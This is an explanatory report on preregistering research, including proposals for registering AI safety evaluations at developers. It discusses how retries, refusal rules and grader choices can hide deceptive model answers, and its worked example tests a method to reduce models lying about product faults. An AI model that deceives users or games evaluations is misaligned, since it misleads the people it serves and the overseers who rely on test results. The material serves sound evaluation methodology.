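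This is a null result too, and it does not show that preregistration has no effect, because the 99% confidence interval includes a rate of about 55% for preregistered studies. The researchers also had to measure the two groups differently. For preregistered studies, they looked up the result of each registered hypothesis. The other studies had no such list, so the researchers counted nearly every statistical result in the paper, including minor ones that the authors may not have cared about.

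Two earlier comparisons found fewer positive results in preregistered studies (48% against 66% in one, 64% against 79% in the other), but both included Registered Reports. Vaccaro cites research of this kind as early evidence that preregistration is working. The matched comparison doesn't support that much optimism about ordinary preregistration.

Preregistered studies had better designs than studies that were not preregistered. Their median sample was 216 people, compared with 116, and 55% included a calculation of statistical power, compared with 23%. Writing a plan may prompt researchers to think about sample size, or careful researchers may be more likely to preregister.

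*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable papers. The reviewers rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

Registered Reports may do better than ordinary preregistration because reviewers check the plan and the journal promises to publish the result. The matched comparison covered only published papers, so it would have missed any preregistered study that researchers dropped after a null result.

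### Where registration has failed

#### Missing results

Many researchers do not follow the US law on reporting trial results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Researchers had posted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. Six years later, an FDA review found that 29.6% of trials past the deadline had no results, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (2026). The two audits covered different trials, but many results were clearly still missing.

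The FDA has rarely used its powers. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency refused campaigners' petition to impose fines but agreed to publish the preliminary notices. In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The campaign group TranspariMED says most of these institutions had probably never heard from the agency about this duty.

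People disagree about why the results are missing. The FDA said that companies and researchers often fail to disclose negative results. Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think deliberate concealment is uncommon. In their experience, the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible, and sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. Whatever the reason, the registry shows that a trial took place and whom to ask about it. Outsiders could not have compiled the FDA's list of 3,000 trials without a registry.

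#### Switched outcomes

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether journals enforce registered plans. They compared the outcomes reported for 67 new trials in five leading medical journals with those the researchers had specified in advance. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without disclosing that they were new. The team sent the journals correction letters for 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of them.

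All five journals had endorsed standards against this kind of switching. Their editors had access to the plans and could have made the same comparison before publication.

#### Vague plans and undisclosed changes

Psychologists often write plans that are too vague to restrict what they do. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* reports that people who counted the hypotheses in a set of registrations agreed only 14% of the time. If readers cannot agree on the number of hypotheses in a plan, they cannot tell whether the authors left one out. Plans written with a detailed template and independently checked for completeness were more restrictive than free-form plans, but still left gaps.

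Even when a plan is clear, researchers often depart from it without telling readers. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every change and nine disclosed none.

Van den Akker and colleagues show how to handle a change to a registered plan properly. After registering their comparison, they decided to exclude hypotheses that predicted no effect. They disclosed and explained the change, and reported the analysis they had originally planned, which gave almost the same result.

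Economists have a registry for randomized trials, but a 2020 review found that over 90% of such trials were not in it, according to Collins in *The preregistration halo*. Only half of the registered trials had been registered before the intervention began.

#### A retracted paper on replication

One embarrassing failure involved leading supporters of preregistration. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had tested 16 new findings using large samples, preregistration and open methods. Replications gave the expected result in 86% of attempts, compared with about half in earlier projects, and the paper credited these practices for the higher rate.

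The paper also stated that the team had preregistered its analyses. Two critics, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, checked this statement against the project's public records and found it untrue of the analyses behind the headline claim. The team had registered the individual experiments, but it had originally set out to study a different question, whether effects shrink as researchers repeat them. The team acknowledged that the statement was wrong. The journal retracted the paper in 2024, citing the missing preregistration as well as outcomes and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data.

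The word "preregistered" had reassured the journal's reviewers and many readers, although it applied to only part of the work. Two outsiders were able to find the problem by using the registration records, which would have been much harder if the team had kept its plans private.

### Does registration improve weak theories?

Some critics think preregistration would do little for science even if everyone followed the rules. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it. If that link is weak, preregistering the test does not make it more informative. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead researchers to better theories.

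Suppose the warmer version in the invented chatbot trial also gives longer answers. The company could register the trial, follow the plan exactly and find that people copy more mistakes, without learning whether warmth or length was the cause. It might then make its chatbot less friendly and find that the problem remained.

Supporters reply that preregistration has a different purpose. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* (2019) argues that it clarifies the difference between planned and unplanned research by reducing unnoticed flexibility. The paper accepts that preregistering takes practice, and that researchers need judgement to respect both the plan and what actually happened.

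Both sides are right, because they are discussing different problems. A plan cannot repair a bad measure, and readers should not treat registration as a mark of quality. But a recorded plan is more useful when theories are weak, because a vague theory leaves researchers free to choose a comparison that a precise theory might dictate. Even a good theory seldom settles whether to exclude people who finish a survey too quickly.

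The criticism also matters less for practical questions. A regulator can decide whether to approve an antidepressant without a full theory of depression, because it mainly needs to know whether patients got better.

Researchers whose work does not follow a fixed plan raise a different objection. *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, a Psychonomic Society piece by someone who builds computational models of how people learn and reason, expresses doubt that preregistration is a good way to make such research transparent. Researchers who develop a model by trial and error make many decisions they could not have foreseen, so a dated log of each decision is more useful than a plan written at the start. Much research on AI safety methods is also trial and error, and would need such a log until the researchers have a definite claim to test.

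### Conditions to check at an AI developer

Registration worked best where researchers needed something from those who required it, such as a journal's acceptance of a paper or a regulator's approval of a drug. It also helped that clinical trials are hard to run in secret, since they involve hospitals, an ethics committee and hundreds of patients, and that repeating one may take years. Automated tests of AI models face few of these obstacles, so a developer would have to deliberately create some of the conditions that medicine already had.

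| Condition | What to check at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Researchers lose something they need if they do not register | Can the company still publish the result, or use it to justify a release, if nobody registered the study? |
| Registration comes before anyone sees the results | Do dated run logs show that staff had not already tried the test on this model or a close relative? |
| The plan is specific | Do two outsiders who read it independently name the same primary outcome, exclusions and test? |
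| The registry is complete | Can an auditor compare it with computing records and find any study that is missing? |
| The people who rely on the evidence can see the plan | Does the model report link to it, or can at least a regulator or auditor read it? |
| Someone compares the plan with the report | Who does this, how many differences have they found, and how many has the company corrected? |
| Results have a deadline, and missing it has a cost | What share of registered studies had results a year after they ended, and has anyone paid a penalty? |

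## What a registration of an AI experiment has to fix

A good registration gives enough detail for someone outside the team to repeat the experiment. Vaccaro sets this as the goal for experiments on AI models and notes that much current AI research falls short of it. Besides a hypothesis and a statistical test, the registration has to include settings that can affect the result, even ones few readers would think to ask about, such as the length at which the software cuts off an answer.

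### Choices that can change a result

The plan should first specify the exact model. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro recommends registering the date of access and the full identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview rather than just GPT-4. For a model that anyone can download, the plan should give the digital fingerprint of the exact file and say whether the team compressed the weights. Gringras (2026) had to discard 2,000 answers from *Safety Under Scaffolding* because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

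The plan should also quote every prompt word for word, including the system prompt, since small changes in wording or layout can change what a model does. Gringras tested a larger change by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the same 70 questions in two formats to see whether it would go along with a user's opinion. It resisted 42% of the time when it had to choose from a list of answers and 75% when it answered in its own words. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because software read off the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open ones.

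Models usually pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and related settings limit which words the model can pick. A model may therefore refuse a request once and comply the next time, so the plan has to say how many answers to collect per question and how to combine them. If a model complies with a harmful request in 10% of attempts, testers who make ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of seeing it comply at least once, and they could report either figure.

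The plan also has to set limits on tokens (words or parts of words), steps and tool use. If two conditions have different limits, the limits can cause a difference in results that looks like an effect of what the study is testing. A tight limit can also leave testers with nothing to score. In Gringras's study, 519 of the 625 empty answers had hit the length limit.

Retries can hide most of a problem. If a model answers deceptively 20% of the time, and staff rerun each deceptive answer once because it looks like a glitch, only 4% of the final answers will be deceptive. A plan can prevent this by allowing retries only when the server returns no text.

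The plan has to say whether testers will leave refusals out, retry them, count them as safe, or count them as a separate category. It also needs a rule for answers that the scoring software cannot read. In one setup, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.6 points lower than with a direct prompt when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and 0.6 points higher when they were left out. The rule for finding the answer in the text also matters. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, and its score on a bias test rose from 76.7% to 93.0% when the software took the last answer instead of the first.

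Many safety tests use a second model as a grader. The plan then needs the grader's exact version and prompt, and a rule for cases where it refuses or where two graders disagree. Grading errors tend to shrink real differences. Suppose the grader catches a share a of deceptive answers and correctly clears a share b of honest ones. If the true share of deceptive answers is p, the graded share is

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

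The graded difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by a + b − 1. With a and b both at 90%, a true fall of 5 points is graded as a fall of 4. This assumes the grader makes the same errors on both models. If the new model writes longer answers and the grader is more lenient with longer answers, the grader can produce a difference where none exists.

The choice of primary outcome can change a conclusion even when the data stay the same. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how widely social media posts spread. Predictions of whether a post would get at least 10 reposts were almost 100% accurate, mainly because so few posts get that many. Predictions of the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had tried both could publish only the first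 and call it a success. The plan should therefore name one primary outcome. It should also say which questions or runs staff will exclude, and include a decision rule that states what result would support the hypothesis and how large the effect has to be.

### Templates for the plan

Vaccaro's template covers these settings and adds a history of the pilots: how many prompts the team tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Readers should know if a team tried 15 prompts, even though doing so isn't necessarily wrong. Collecting fresh data corrects for a best pilot score that was high by chance, but not for picking the one prompt on which a real effect is unusually strong. Only the pilot history would alert readers to that.

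Some experiments have to change as they run, and Vaccaro allows this if the team writes the rules for those changes in advance. In her example, the team adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switches to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%.

Any single combination of model, prompt and settings is somewhat arbitrary, as Vaccaro showed by running 2,430 versions of one experiment. A team can instead register a set of combinations and report the results for every one. The plan then has to say how the team will combine the results, for example by pooling them or taking the worst case. The worst case is often more useful for a hazard test, since an attacker can choose whichever prompt works. Vaccaro points out that a study that registers three models and reports all three provides far stronger evidence than one that tests six and reports only the three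 that "worked".

PREP-Eval, a protocol by Carro and colleagues, has six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing them and drawing conclusions. Evaluators register at the end of the planning phase (step 3.2). In the last step (6.4), they file a final report that explains any departures from the plan.

Vaccaro expects teams to run pilots before they register and disclose them at registration, whereas PREP-Eval places pilots after registration, at step 4.1, and has evaluators document any changes they make as a result. PREP-Eval also lets evaluators adjust the analysis plan at step 5.1, after a first look at the data. Readers should treat any analysis changed at that point as exploratory.

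Carro and colleagues applied the protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so they have not yet shown how it works when a team uses it from the start. They advise against using it for purely exploratory work, for routine tests with settled methods, or on a very short timeline. Tests in the last weeks before a model's release may well be too rushed for it, although a developer could write a standard plan in advance and reuse it for each model.

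Hofman and colleagues tried an earlier, shorter template with six doctoral students in machine learning. The template is designed for predictive modelling, in which researchers train a model on some data and test it on data they held back. Researchers register twice. Before training, they define the problem and the measure of success. Before testing, they describe the finished model, say whether they have already looked at the test data, and list any changes to the first plan. Registering twice would suit work on safety training methods, where staff need freedom to adjust a method before they test it.

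In 90-minute sessions, each student used the template while building a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to their choices before training the model. One student registered a method for filling in missing answers and kept to it even after coming to prefer another.

In the interviews afterwards, five of the six saw benefits, and four said registration could reduce the machine learning equivalent of p-hacking. All six also saw obstacles, such as the time registration takes and the difficulty of choosing the best measure in advance. One pointed out that a researcher could register a plan and depart from it without anyone noticing. Another proposed time-stamped logs of data preparation and training as a check.

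The interviewers also asked what the students would do if the test score was lower than they expected. Three described going back to the test data, which would make any later score unreliable unless they disclosed it. Two of those three thought they should be able to keep updating their registration. Six students from one university cannot show how common such misunderstandings are. But all six had just used the template, so developers who give staff a form probably also need to explain why the plan has to stay fixed.

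### A registered safety evaluation

Gringras, a researcher at Harvard, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Gringras's own study, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, is one of the exceptions. It tested whether models stay as safe inside a scaffold, the software around a model that breaks up tasks, provides tools or checks its work. Before collecting data, Gringras registered four main hypotheses, the statistical model, the scoring rules and an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points, below which differences would count as negligible.

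Gringras tested six leading models directly and in three scaffolds. The first let a model reason in steps with simple tools. The second used another copy of the model to criticize its draft answer. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, answered the parts separately and combined the results. The 2,617 test questions measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (going along with a user's opinion) and whether a model refused harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

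Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when prompted directly and 68.6% of the time with map-reduce, a fall of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). With each of the other two scaffolds, the fall was 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the 2-point margin. Without a registered margin, a developer could have chosen to stress either the significance or the small size.

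The pooled figures hid large differences. The scaffold with a critic lowered the score on the bias test by 7.6 points and raised the truthfulness score by 4.1. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks met the standard for equivalence. A company that registered a pooled score as its only outcome could follow its plan and report no meaningful change even if its model did much worse on one test.

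The plan also put failed predictions on record. Gringras made a specific prediction for each benchmark but confirmed only the one about sycophancy. Truthfulness was meant to be a control that scaffolds would not affect, but map-reduce cut that score from 83.5% to 64.2%, probably in part because it usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question. When Gringras put the options back in a follow-up test on 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, and the fifth recovered nothing.

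The scoring method could create or reverse findings. For the refusal questions, the plan named a language model as the grader, but an earlier version of the paper used software that looked for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed poorly, and the software would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, a measure of how DeepSeek handled borderline questions fell by 14.2 points with the software as grader but rose by 3.6 with the model. The software also flagged leaked information in 39.3% of the cases checked, and the model in 4.4%. Gringras later returned to the registered grader and disclosed the change.

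Registration does not protect against bugs. In a side experiment, software that searched answers for a letter sometimes mistook the word "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" for the letter. This contributed to a 48-point gap between two agent systems, and the gap shrank to 15 points after a correction. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers.

The paper's log lists nine departures from the plan. Gringras later brought four of them back into line, including the grader, and five remain:

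- All answers had a limit of 1,024 tokens because of a configuration error, although the plan allowed 2,048 in scaffolds.
- The study included a sixth model.
- A different statistical model replaced the registered one.
- The main analysis used only the short version of each prompt.
- About 400 alternative analyses replaced the 1,000 to 2,000 in the plan.

The original sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. Gringras replaced them through an addendum after collecting some data, and kept the old ones as a control. The change matters because the only prediction that came true was about sycophancy. A second registered experiment was supposed to use new questions, but it reused 600 from the main study and skipped the planned tests, so Gringras presents its results as purely descriptive.

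### A worked registration

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new training method makes a model less deceptive. Staff use a small research model, so they can afford to train it many times. In each test scenario, the model plays a sales agent whose briefing describes a fault in a product, and a customer asks about that fault. Since the facts are in the prompt, a false answer is unlikely to be an honest mistake. The registration could look like this:

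| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The method reduces the share of deceptive answers. |
| Models | 10 pairs of training runs from the same starting model (fingerprint attached). The runs in a pair share a random seed and differ only in whether they use the method. |
| Prompts | 500 scenarios and one system prompt, attached word for word. |
| Sampling | One answer per scenario, at temperature 1, with seeds attached. |
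| Budget | 1,000 tokens and no tools. The grader scores cut-off answers as they stand. |
| Retries | Only if the server returns no text, and at most three times. |
| Exclusions | If an answer is still missing, staff drop that scenario for both models in the pair and report how many they dropped. |
| Grader | A named model version with the attached prompt. It does not see which model wrote an answer. |
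| Check on the grader | Two people label 400 answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the grader matches their agreed labels less than 90% of the time, the study is inconclusive. |
| Primary outcome | The fall in deceptive answers as a share of all answers, averaged over the 10 pairs. Refusals count as not deceptive. |
| Smallest effect of interest | A fall of 5 percentage points. |
| Limit on refusals | If refusals rise by more than 5 points, the main conclusion has to say so. |
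| Decision rule | Staff calculate a 95% confidence interval for the fall and use the matching sentence from the attached list. |
| Pilot history | Staff tried six system prompts and trained four pairs of models. The fall averaged 6 points, with a standard deviation of 4. The main study uses new runs and new scenarios. |

The limit on refusals is there because a model that refuses everything never lies. Suppose the original model lied in 20% of scenarios. If the new model refused half of the scenarios and lied at the same 20% rate in the rest, it would lie in 10% overall.

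The number of training runs matters more here than the number of scenarios. Training is partly random, so two runs of the same method can give different models. In the pilot, the fall varied between pairs of models with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If about 20% of answers are deceptive, using only 500 scenarios would by itself produce a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points, and randomness in training would produce roughly 3.1 (their squares add up to the square of 4). More scenarios would reduce only the first. Even with unlimited scenarios, an estimate from a single pair of models could be 6 points too high or too low.

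With 10 pairs, the 95% interval should extend this far on either side of the average:

2.26 × 4/√10 = 2.9 points

The 2.26 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for the small number of pairs. If the true fall is 5 points, the study has about a 94% chance of producing an interval entirely above zero. If the method does nothing, the study has the same chance of producing an interval entirely below 5. With eight pairs, both chances would drop to about 86%.

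Staff also write the conclusion for each possible result in advance:

| 95% interval for the fall | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 5 points | "The method reduced deceptive answers by a worthwhile amount." |
| Above 0, and includes 5 | "The method reduced deceptive answers, but perhaps by too little to matter." |
| Above 0, and entirely below 5 | "The method reduced deceptive answers, but by too little to matter." |
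| Includes 0, and entirely below 5 | "The method did not reduce deceptive answers by a worthwhile amount." |
| Includes both 0 and 5 | "The study could not tell whether the method works." |
| Entirely below 0 | "The method increased deceptive answers." |

Suppose the average fall is 3.1 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 6.0. The p-value is below 0.05, so without a plan the company might have announced that its method "significantly reduces deception". Under the plan, it has to add that the reduction may be too small to matter.

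For a very large model, the developer could probably afford only one training run of each version. A similar plan would still work, but the conclusion would apply to those two models and not to the method in general.

### Objections

Horton, Filippas and Manning, who use language models to simulate people in economics experiments, questioned in 2023 whether registering such experiments is useful. They argued that registration works for traditional experiments because high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be".

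Vaccaro, who quotes them, draws the opposite conclusion, that if cost no longer limits the search for a good result, something else has to. She compares AI experiments to reviews of existing studies, which researchers can also redo at almost no cost. Registries for such reviews now have wide support because reviewers have so much freedom to choose which studies and outcomes to include.

Inexpensive reruns offer some protection, since a sceptic can repeat an experiment with different prompts. But outsiders usually cannot rerun tests of an unreleased model, so Horton and colleagues' argument is weakest for many of the studies developers use to justify a release.

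A team could also register its plan after seeing the results. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to state that data collection has not begun and to disclose any pilots. She accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but a false statement on record is riskier for them than saying nothing, especially if they also have to share raw outputs. Carro and colleagues suggest public registration with feedback. If an auditor or review committee requires even minor changes to the plan, a team that has secretly finished its study can no longer use the results as they are.

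Another answer, proposed in the title of *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, is to register the analysis before the model comes out. This works less well for developers, who can test their own models long before release. They could instead ask an outsider to write the test scenarios after registration, or let an auditor check dated run logs.

Vaccaro argues that publishing code is not enough, though many machine learning researchers already do it and some think it is. Code lets others repeat the final version of an experiment but does not show the earlier versions, so busy reviewers have to search for alternatives that the original team already knows about. In Gringras's case, readers could have seen from the code that the software matched refusal phrases, but they needed the plan to know that it was supposed to use a different grader.

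Vaccaro argues that researchers with a fixed plan can still report surprises as exploratory and follow them up, in reply to another worry, that they would ignore them. Gringras did something close to this, following up unexpected results with map-reduce in a new experiment on question formats, with 4,400 answers. Gringras fixed the experiment's design before collecting the data but still labelled it exploratory. The figures of 42% and 75% for Claude Opus 4.6 come from this experiment.

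## Accepting machine learning papers before the results are known

A team can follow its detailed plan exactly and still find that no journal will publish the result. Registered Reports avoid this because the journal decides whether to publish before anyone runs the experiment. *Results-blind Reviewing* (Beel, Breuer and colleagues, 2023) reports that by January 2023 more than 300 journals offered them or something similar. Machine learning researchers have tried the format only in small trials.

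### How a Registered Report works

The format splits ordinary peer review into two halves, as van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, explain. If the company in the invented chatbot trial used it, the steps would be:

1. Staff send a journal their question, hypothesis, methods and analysis plan before they recruit anyone.
2. Reviewers criticize the plan and staff revise it. A reviewer might point out that with 100 people in each group, even identical results could not rule out a 5-point rise in copied mistakes, and ask for about 800 in each.
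3. The journal accepts the paper in principle, which means that it promises to publish if staff carry out the plan.
4. Staff run the study and add the results.
5. Reviewers check that staff followed the plan, explained any changes and drew conclusions that the data support. They can reject the paper if staff dropped the primary outcome without explanation, but not because the result is null.

The first review can catch a mistake before anyone has spent money on running the experiment. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that this should appeal to machine learning researchers as computing costs rise.

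The format also gives authors a reason to write up null results, which a registry alone does not. Suppose a researcher would give ten weeks of work for a publication, and writing a paper takes two. If journals accept 60% of papers with positive results and 10% of those with null results, writing up a positive result is worth six weeks on average and writing up a null result is worth one. That is less than the two weeks of writing, so the researcher won't write up the null result, even if the study is in a registry. After acceptance in principle, writing up either result is worth about ten weeks, and the researcher has much less to gain from searching the data for a positive one.

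The journal's promise to publish does not bind the authors, who can still withdraw. A Registered Report is therefore weaker than a publication commitment by the developer. But if the accepted plan is public, outsiders can see that a paper is missing and ask what happened to it.

Beel and colleagues, who work on search engines and recommender systems, recommend that their field first try a simpler version called results-blind review. Authors finish the study and submit two copies of the paper, one with the results removed. Reviewers make a first decision on the copy without results, then read the full paper and make a final decision. This protects less well against selective reporting, because authors already know the results when they choose what to submit. A developer could submit only its reassuring studies, and reviewers would have no way to tell.

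### The trials of 2019 to 2021

The first machine learning trial took place at a workshop, a small event attached to the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision. Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (2019), in *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, asked for plans by 20 July and set aside eleven weeks from 10 August for the experiments. Few teams took part. CVF's proceedings page, *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019), lists five papers, and VisionBib's *Journals starting with prer*, a computer vision bibliography, lists seven.

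Three of the four organizers then helped run a larger trial in December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues argued in *The pre-registration experiment* (2020) that the field mostly rewards researchers for beating the best score on a benchmark, so they leave out their failures and other groups waste time repeating them.

Proceedings of Machine Learning Research published the results the following July in *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021), a volume of 23 papers. It includes seven of the eight proposals that teams had presented as talks. Judging by the abstracts, seven papers (30%) had negative or inconclusive results and nine had positive ones. One team had predicted that three features of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, would make a simulated version harder to fool with doctored inputs,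 but none did. Another built a partly quantum system to play two Atari games and got no meaningful results.

The other seven abstracts do not give the team's findings, and some still read like the original proposal. Of the 16 that do, 56% reported positive results, not far from the 44% that Scheel and colleagues found for Registered Reports in psychology. But the sample is small, and there is no matched group of ordinary papers to compare it with.

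Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the 2020 trial a success in *The pre-registration workshop* and said people had asked them to repeat it. They ran it again at NeurIPS in December 2021. The workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals with submission numbers up to 29, so around 30 teams may have applied. The accepted teams had more than six months to finish their experiments. A second review would then check only that they had made a "good-faith attempt" to carry out their proposals.

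Only three results papers followed, according to the entry *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. The other seven teams may have published elsewhere, run out of time or given up after a bad result. The website still lists their proposals, so readers can ask the teams what happened.

The format does not seem to have continued at NeurIPS. dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists only the 2020 and 2021 editions, and the organizers do not appear to have said why they stopped. At the 2021 workshop, the organizers presented a tally of earlier positive and negative results, and authors from 2020 discussed their experience in a panel. Neither group seems to have published a written evaluation.

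The low completion rate in 2021 is one likely reason. Prestige may be another, because machine learning researchers build careers on papers at the main conferences, and a team with a good result could publish there instead of in a workshop volume. Beel and colleagues, who proposed a results-blind track, warned that authors might see it as a place for failed experiments and said it would have to be a prestigious part of an established conference.

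### Objections from language researchers

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, have debated the format but have not widely adopted it. In 2021 van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration, and knew of no NLP journal that offered Registered Reports. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers.

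The sceptic in the dialogue objects that the people who write papers also review them, so an extra round of review would save computing power but not people's time. The supporter replies that commenting on a plan takes much less time than writing a full paper, and that the same reviewers would later review the finished paper faster.

Deciding when to register is harder, because most NLP papers reuse existing datasets that the researchers may already have explored. If researchers had to register before the data existed, each dataset would support only one registered study. The supporter welcomes this as a reason to build new test sets, since the whole field has been tuning its models to the old ones. That reply works well for a developer's safety tests, because staff often write new scenarios anyway.

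The sceptic also suggests that preregistration could make publication bias worse if researchers submit only hypotheses they are confident will succeed. At least seven teams at the 2020 workshop proposed ideas that did not clearly work, which is some evidence against this.

### Venues for negative results

Researchers who already have a null result can submit it to one of several venues that now accept them. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, called on the machine learning community to make publishing null results normal.

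The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop began at NeurIPS in 2020. It first covered only probabilistic machine learning and widened its scope the next year, according to ICBINB's *I (Still) Can't Believe It's Not Better! Workshop*. The call for papers from ICBINB (2021) invited unexpected negative results if the authors could explain why the idea had failed.

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2026) announced its seventh edition for October 2026. It takes papers of up to four pages. A failed method is most likely to qualify if many practitioners would have thought it reasonable to try and the authors can explain why it failed. Welcome topics include two that matter for safety: models that break the policies they were trained to follow, and unforeseen consequences in AI agents. For this edition, the organizers also asked authors to name the paper that reported the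 original positive result, so that both teams could discuss it.

The main conferences are harder to get into. NeurIPS (2026) let authors submit a main-track paper as a "Negative Results" contribution, but set a high bar for significance and originality. Its two examples are a proof that a risk score cannot meet several standards of fairness at once and a paper showing that standard explanations of why neural networks work on new data were inadequate. Both are famous, and neither is much like a report that a safety method failed. NeurIPS also made room for repeat studies by turning an existing reproducibility challenge into an official track (*Call for Reproducibility Papers*, 2026).

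These venues judge a study after the results are in, so they select failures that are surprising or easy to explain. Suppose a company tests 20 ways of making a model more honest, and 4 work. Of the 16 failures, 3 are surprising and have a good explanation. If the company publishes those 3 and the 4 successes, readers will see a success rate of 57% instead of 20%. Other researchers will keep trying the 13 unpublished methods, which failed for dull or unknown reasons.

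Asking authors to explain a null result also encourages them to find an explanation in the data they already have, and that explanation would then need its own test. If publication were guaranteed in advance, a team could report that the method did not work and that it does not know why.

### Scher's registry and journal for AI safety

Aaron Scher's post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposed combining a registry with a journal that would guarantee publication. Scher hoped this would help researchers waste less time on ideas others had already tried. He also thought automated researchers might one day read thousands of small negative results, far more than a person could, and use them to predict how AI systems will behave.

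He then listed the reasons he doubted it would work. A failed experiment is almost worthless as evidence unless readers trust that the team ran it competently, so the journal would need reviewers to keep weak studies out. The people best able to review them might have better things to do. Some safety work is private and would never enter the registry. Authors might not bother to write up failures for a journal their colleagues did not respect, and without many authors the journal would be of little use.

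Scher was also concerned about hazardous information. Researchers should not have to publish a dangerous result because they registered the study, but registering a study and then staying silent could itself reveal that they had found something. Leaving dangerous topics out of the registry might create obvious gaps that a novice could fill in. Scher thought this last objection was too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of the field.

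AI agents that can draft papers have since weakened the objection that writing up failures takes effort. But they have also worsened the shortage of reviewers, because a registry could now receive far more studies than people can check. The privacy objection matters most for developer-run studies. A voluntary registry would mostly attract researchers already willing to share their failures, and a developer could stay out without giving a reason.

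### A proposed mandate

*Reproducibility* (2025), by Israel and Gabryel Mason-Williams, argues that policymakers cannot govern AI well while so many of the findings they rely on may be unreliable. The paper recommends mandatory preregistration for AI research, which would not depend on researchers volunteering. It also recommends larger samples, the publication of negative results and more funding for workshops that encourage people to write them up. It says the NeurIPS trials were small and attracted few submissions.

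The paper's main warning is a 2010 economics study which reported that growth falls sharply once a country's debt passes a certain level. Governments cited it to support spending cuts. Researchers who tried to repeat the analysis found missing data and calculation errors, and the corrected data showed no common trend. This is a good argument for checking research before basing policy on it, but a weak one for preregistration, because sharing the data would have caught the calculation errors but a preregistered plan would not have.

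The paper says that journals, conferences and reviewers would also have to agree to the mandate. A rule that depends on them could not cover a model report that a company publishes on its own website. A regulator would have more influence if it gave less weight to safety evidence from unregistered studies.

### What might attract developers' staff

Staff at AI companies often publish on a company site without going through a journal, so guaranteed publication is worth less to them than to an academic. In the earlier calculation, acceptance in principle made a null result worth ten weeks of one researcher's time. A company would lose far more than that by publishing a result that could delay a product, and a manager could withdraw the paper.

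Review also takes time that a company may not have before a release. The 2021 workshop took almost five weeks to go from submissions to decisions, though reviewers had only one week to read the proposals. A standard plan that staff reuse for each model would need outside review only once. Research on safety methods rarely has such a tight deadline and would suit the format better.

Workshops on negative results are probably the easiest option for staff to accept, since a four-page paper takes little work and nobody has to promise anything in advance. The organizers of the 2026 NLP workshop include people from Google DeepMind, Google Research and Microsoft. But because they require no advance promise, these workshops do the least to stop a company from choosing which failures to reveal.

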